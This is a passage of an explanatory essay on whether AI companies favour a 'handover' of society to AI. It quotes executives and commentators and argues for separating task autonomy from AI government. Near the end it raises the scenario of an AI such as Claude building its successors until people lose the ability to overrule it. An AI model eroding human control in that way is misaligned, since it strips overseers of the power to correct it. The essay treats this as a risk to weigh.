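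Rival executives had spoken out against this idea before the report appeared. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". He said that losing all control and voice in return for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

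Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has attacked what he calls the "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take over as the driving force of society. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not necessarily because they think it is good.

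Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task. He compared AI government to autocracy and said that even if it made decisions more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes.

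Amodei's view of giving AI more autonomy in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish is "mixed". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives", though some uses may need to slow down or stop. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans.

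Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei. In February, he had told The New York Times that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That fits his distinction if he meant tasks like driving. An essay he wrote in 2024 comes closer to endorsing a handover, because it describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people, though describing such an economy isn't the same as recommending it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Mowshowitz instead criticizes most AI companies for opposing a handover without a workable alternative.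 The only alternative that he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI.

The expected-harm argument helps explain why Amodei's distinction is a good one. Drivers want to avoid crashes and emergency brakes are designed to prevent them, so the only question is whether a crash is about to happen, and engineers can check the answer afterwards. People who disagree about taxes or punishment often disagree about what counts as harm. An AI can't settle that by being more accurate, and giving it the last word would mean choosing its values over those of the people who lost the argument. The self-driving example therefore supports handing over driving, but not government. Even for driving, a better average record wouldn't show that the car is right when an attentive person disagrees with it.

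It is hardest to decide who should have the last word when completing a task changes who is in control. An AI that designs its successor is writing software, but if people no longer understand the result, they may lose the ability to overrule it without ever having chosen to give it up. Amodei said that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for its model Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, and that "we may want limits" on such work. As The Straits Times noted, he didn't say where the limits should be, and Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September.
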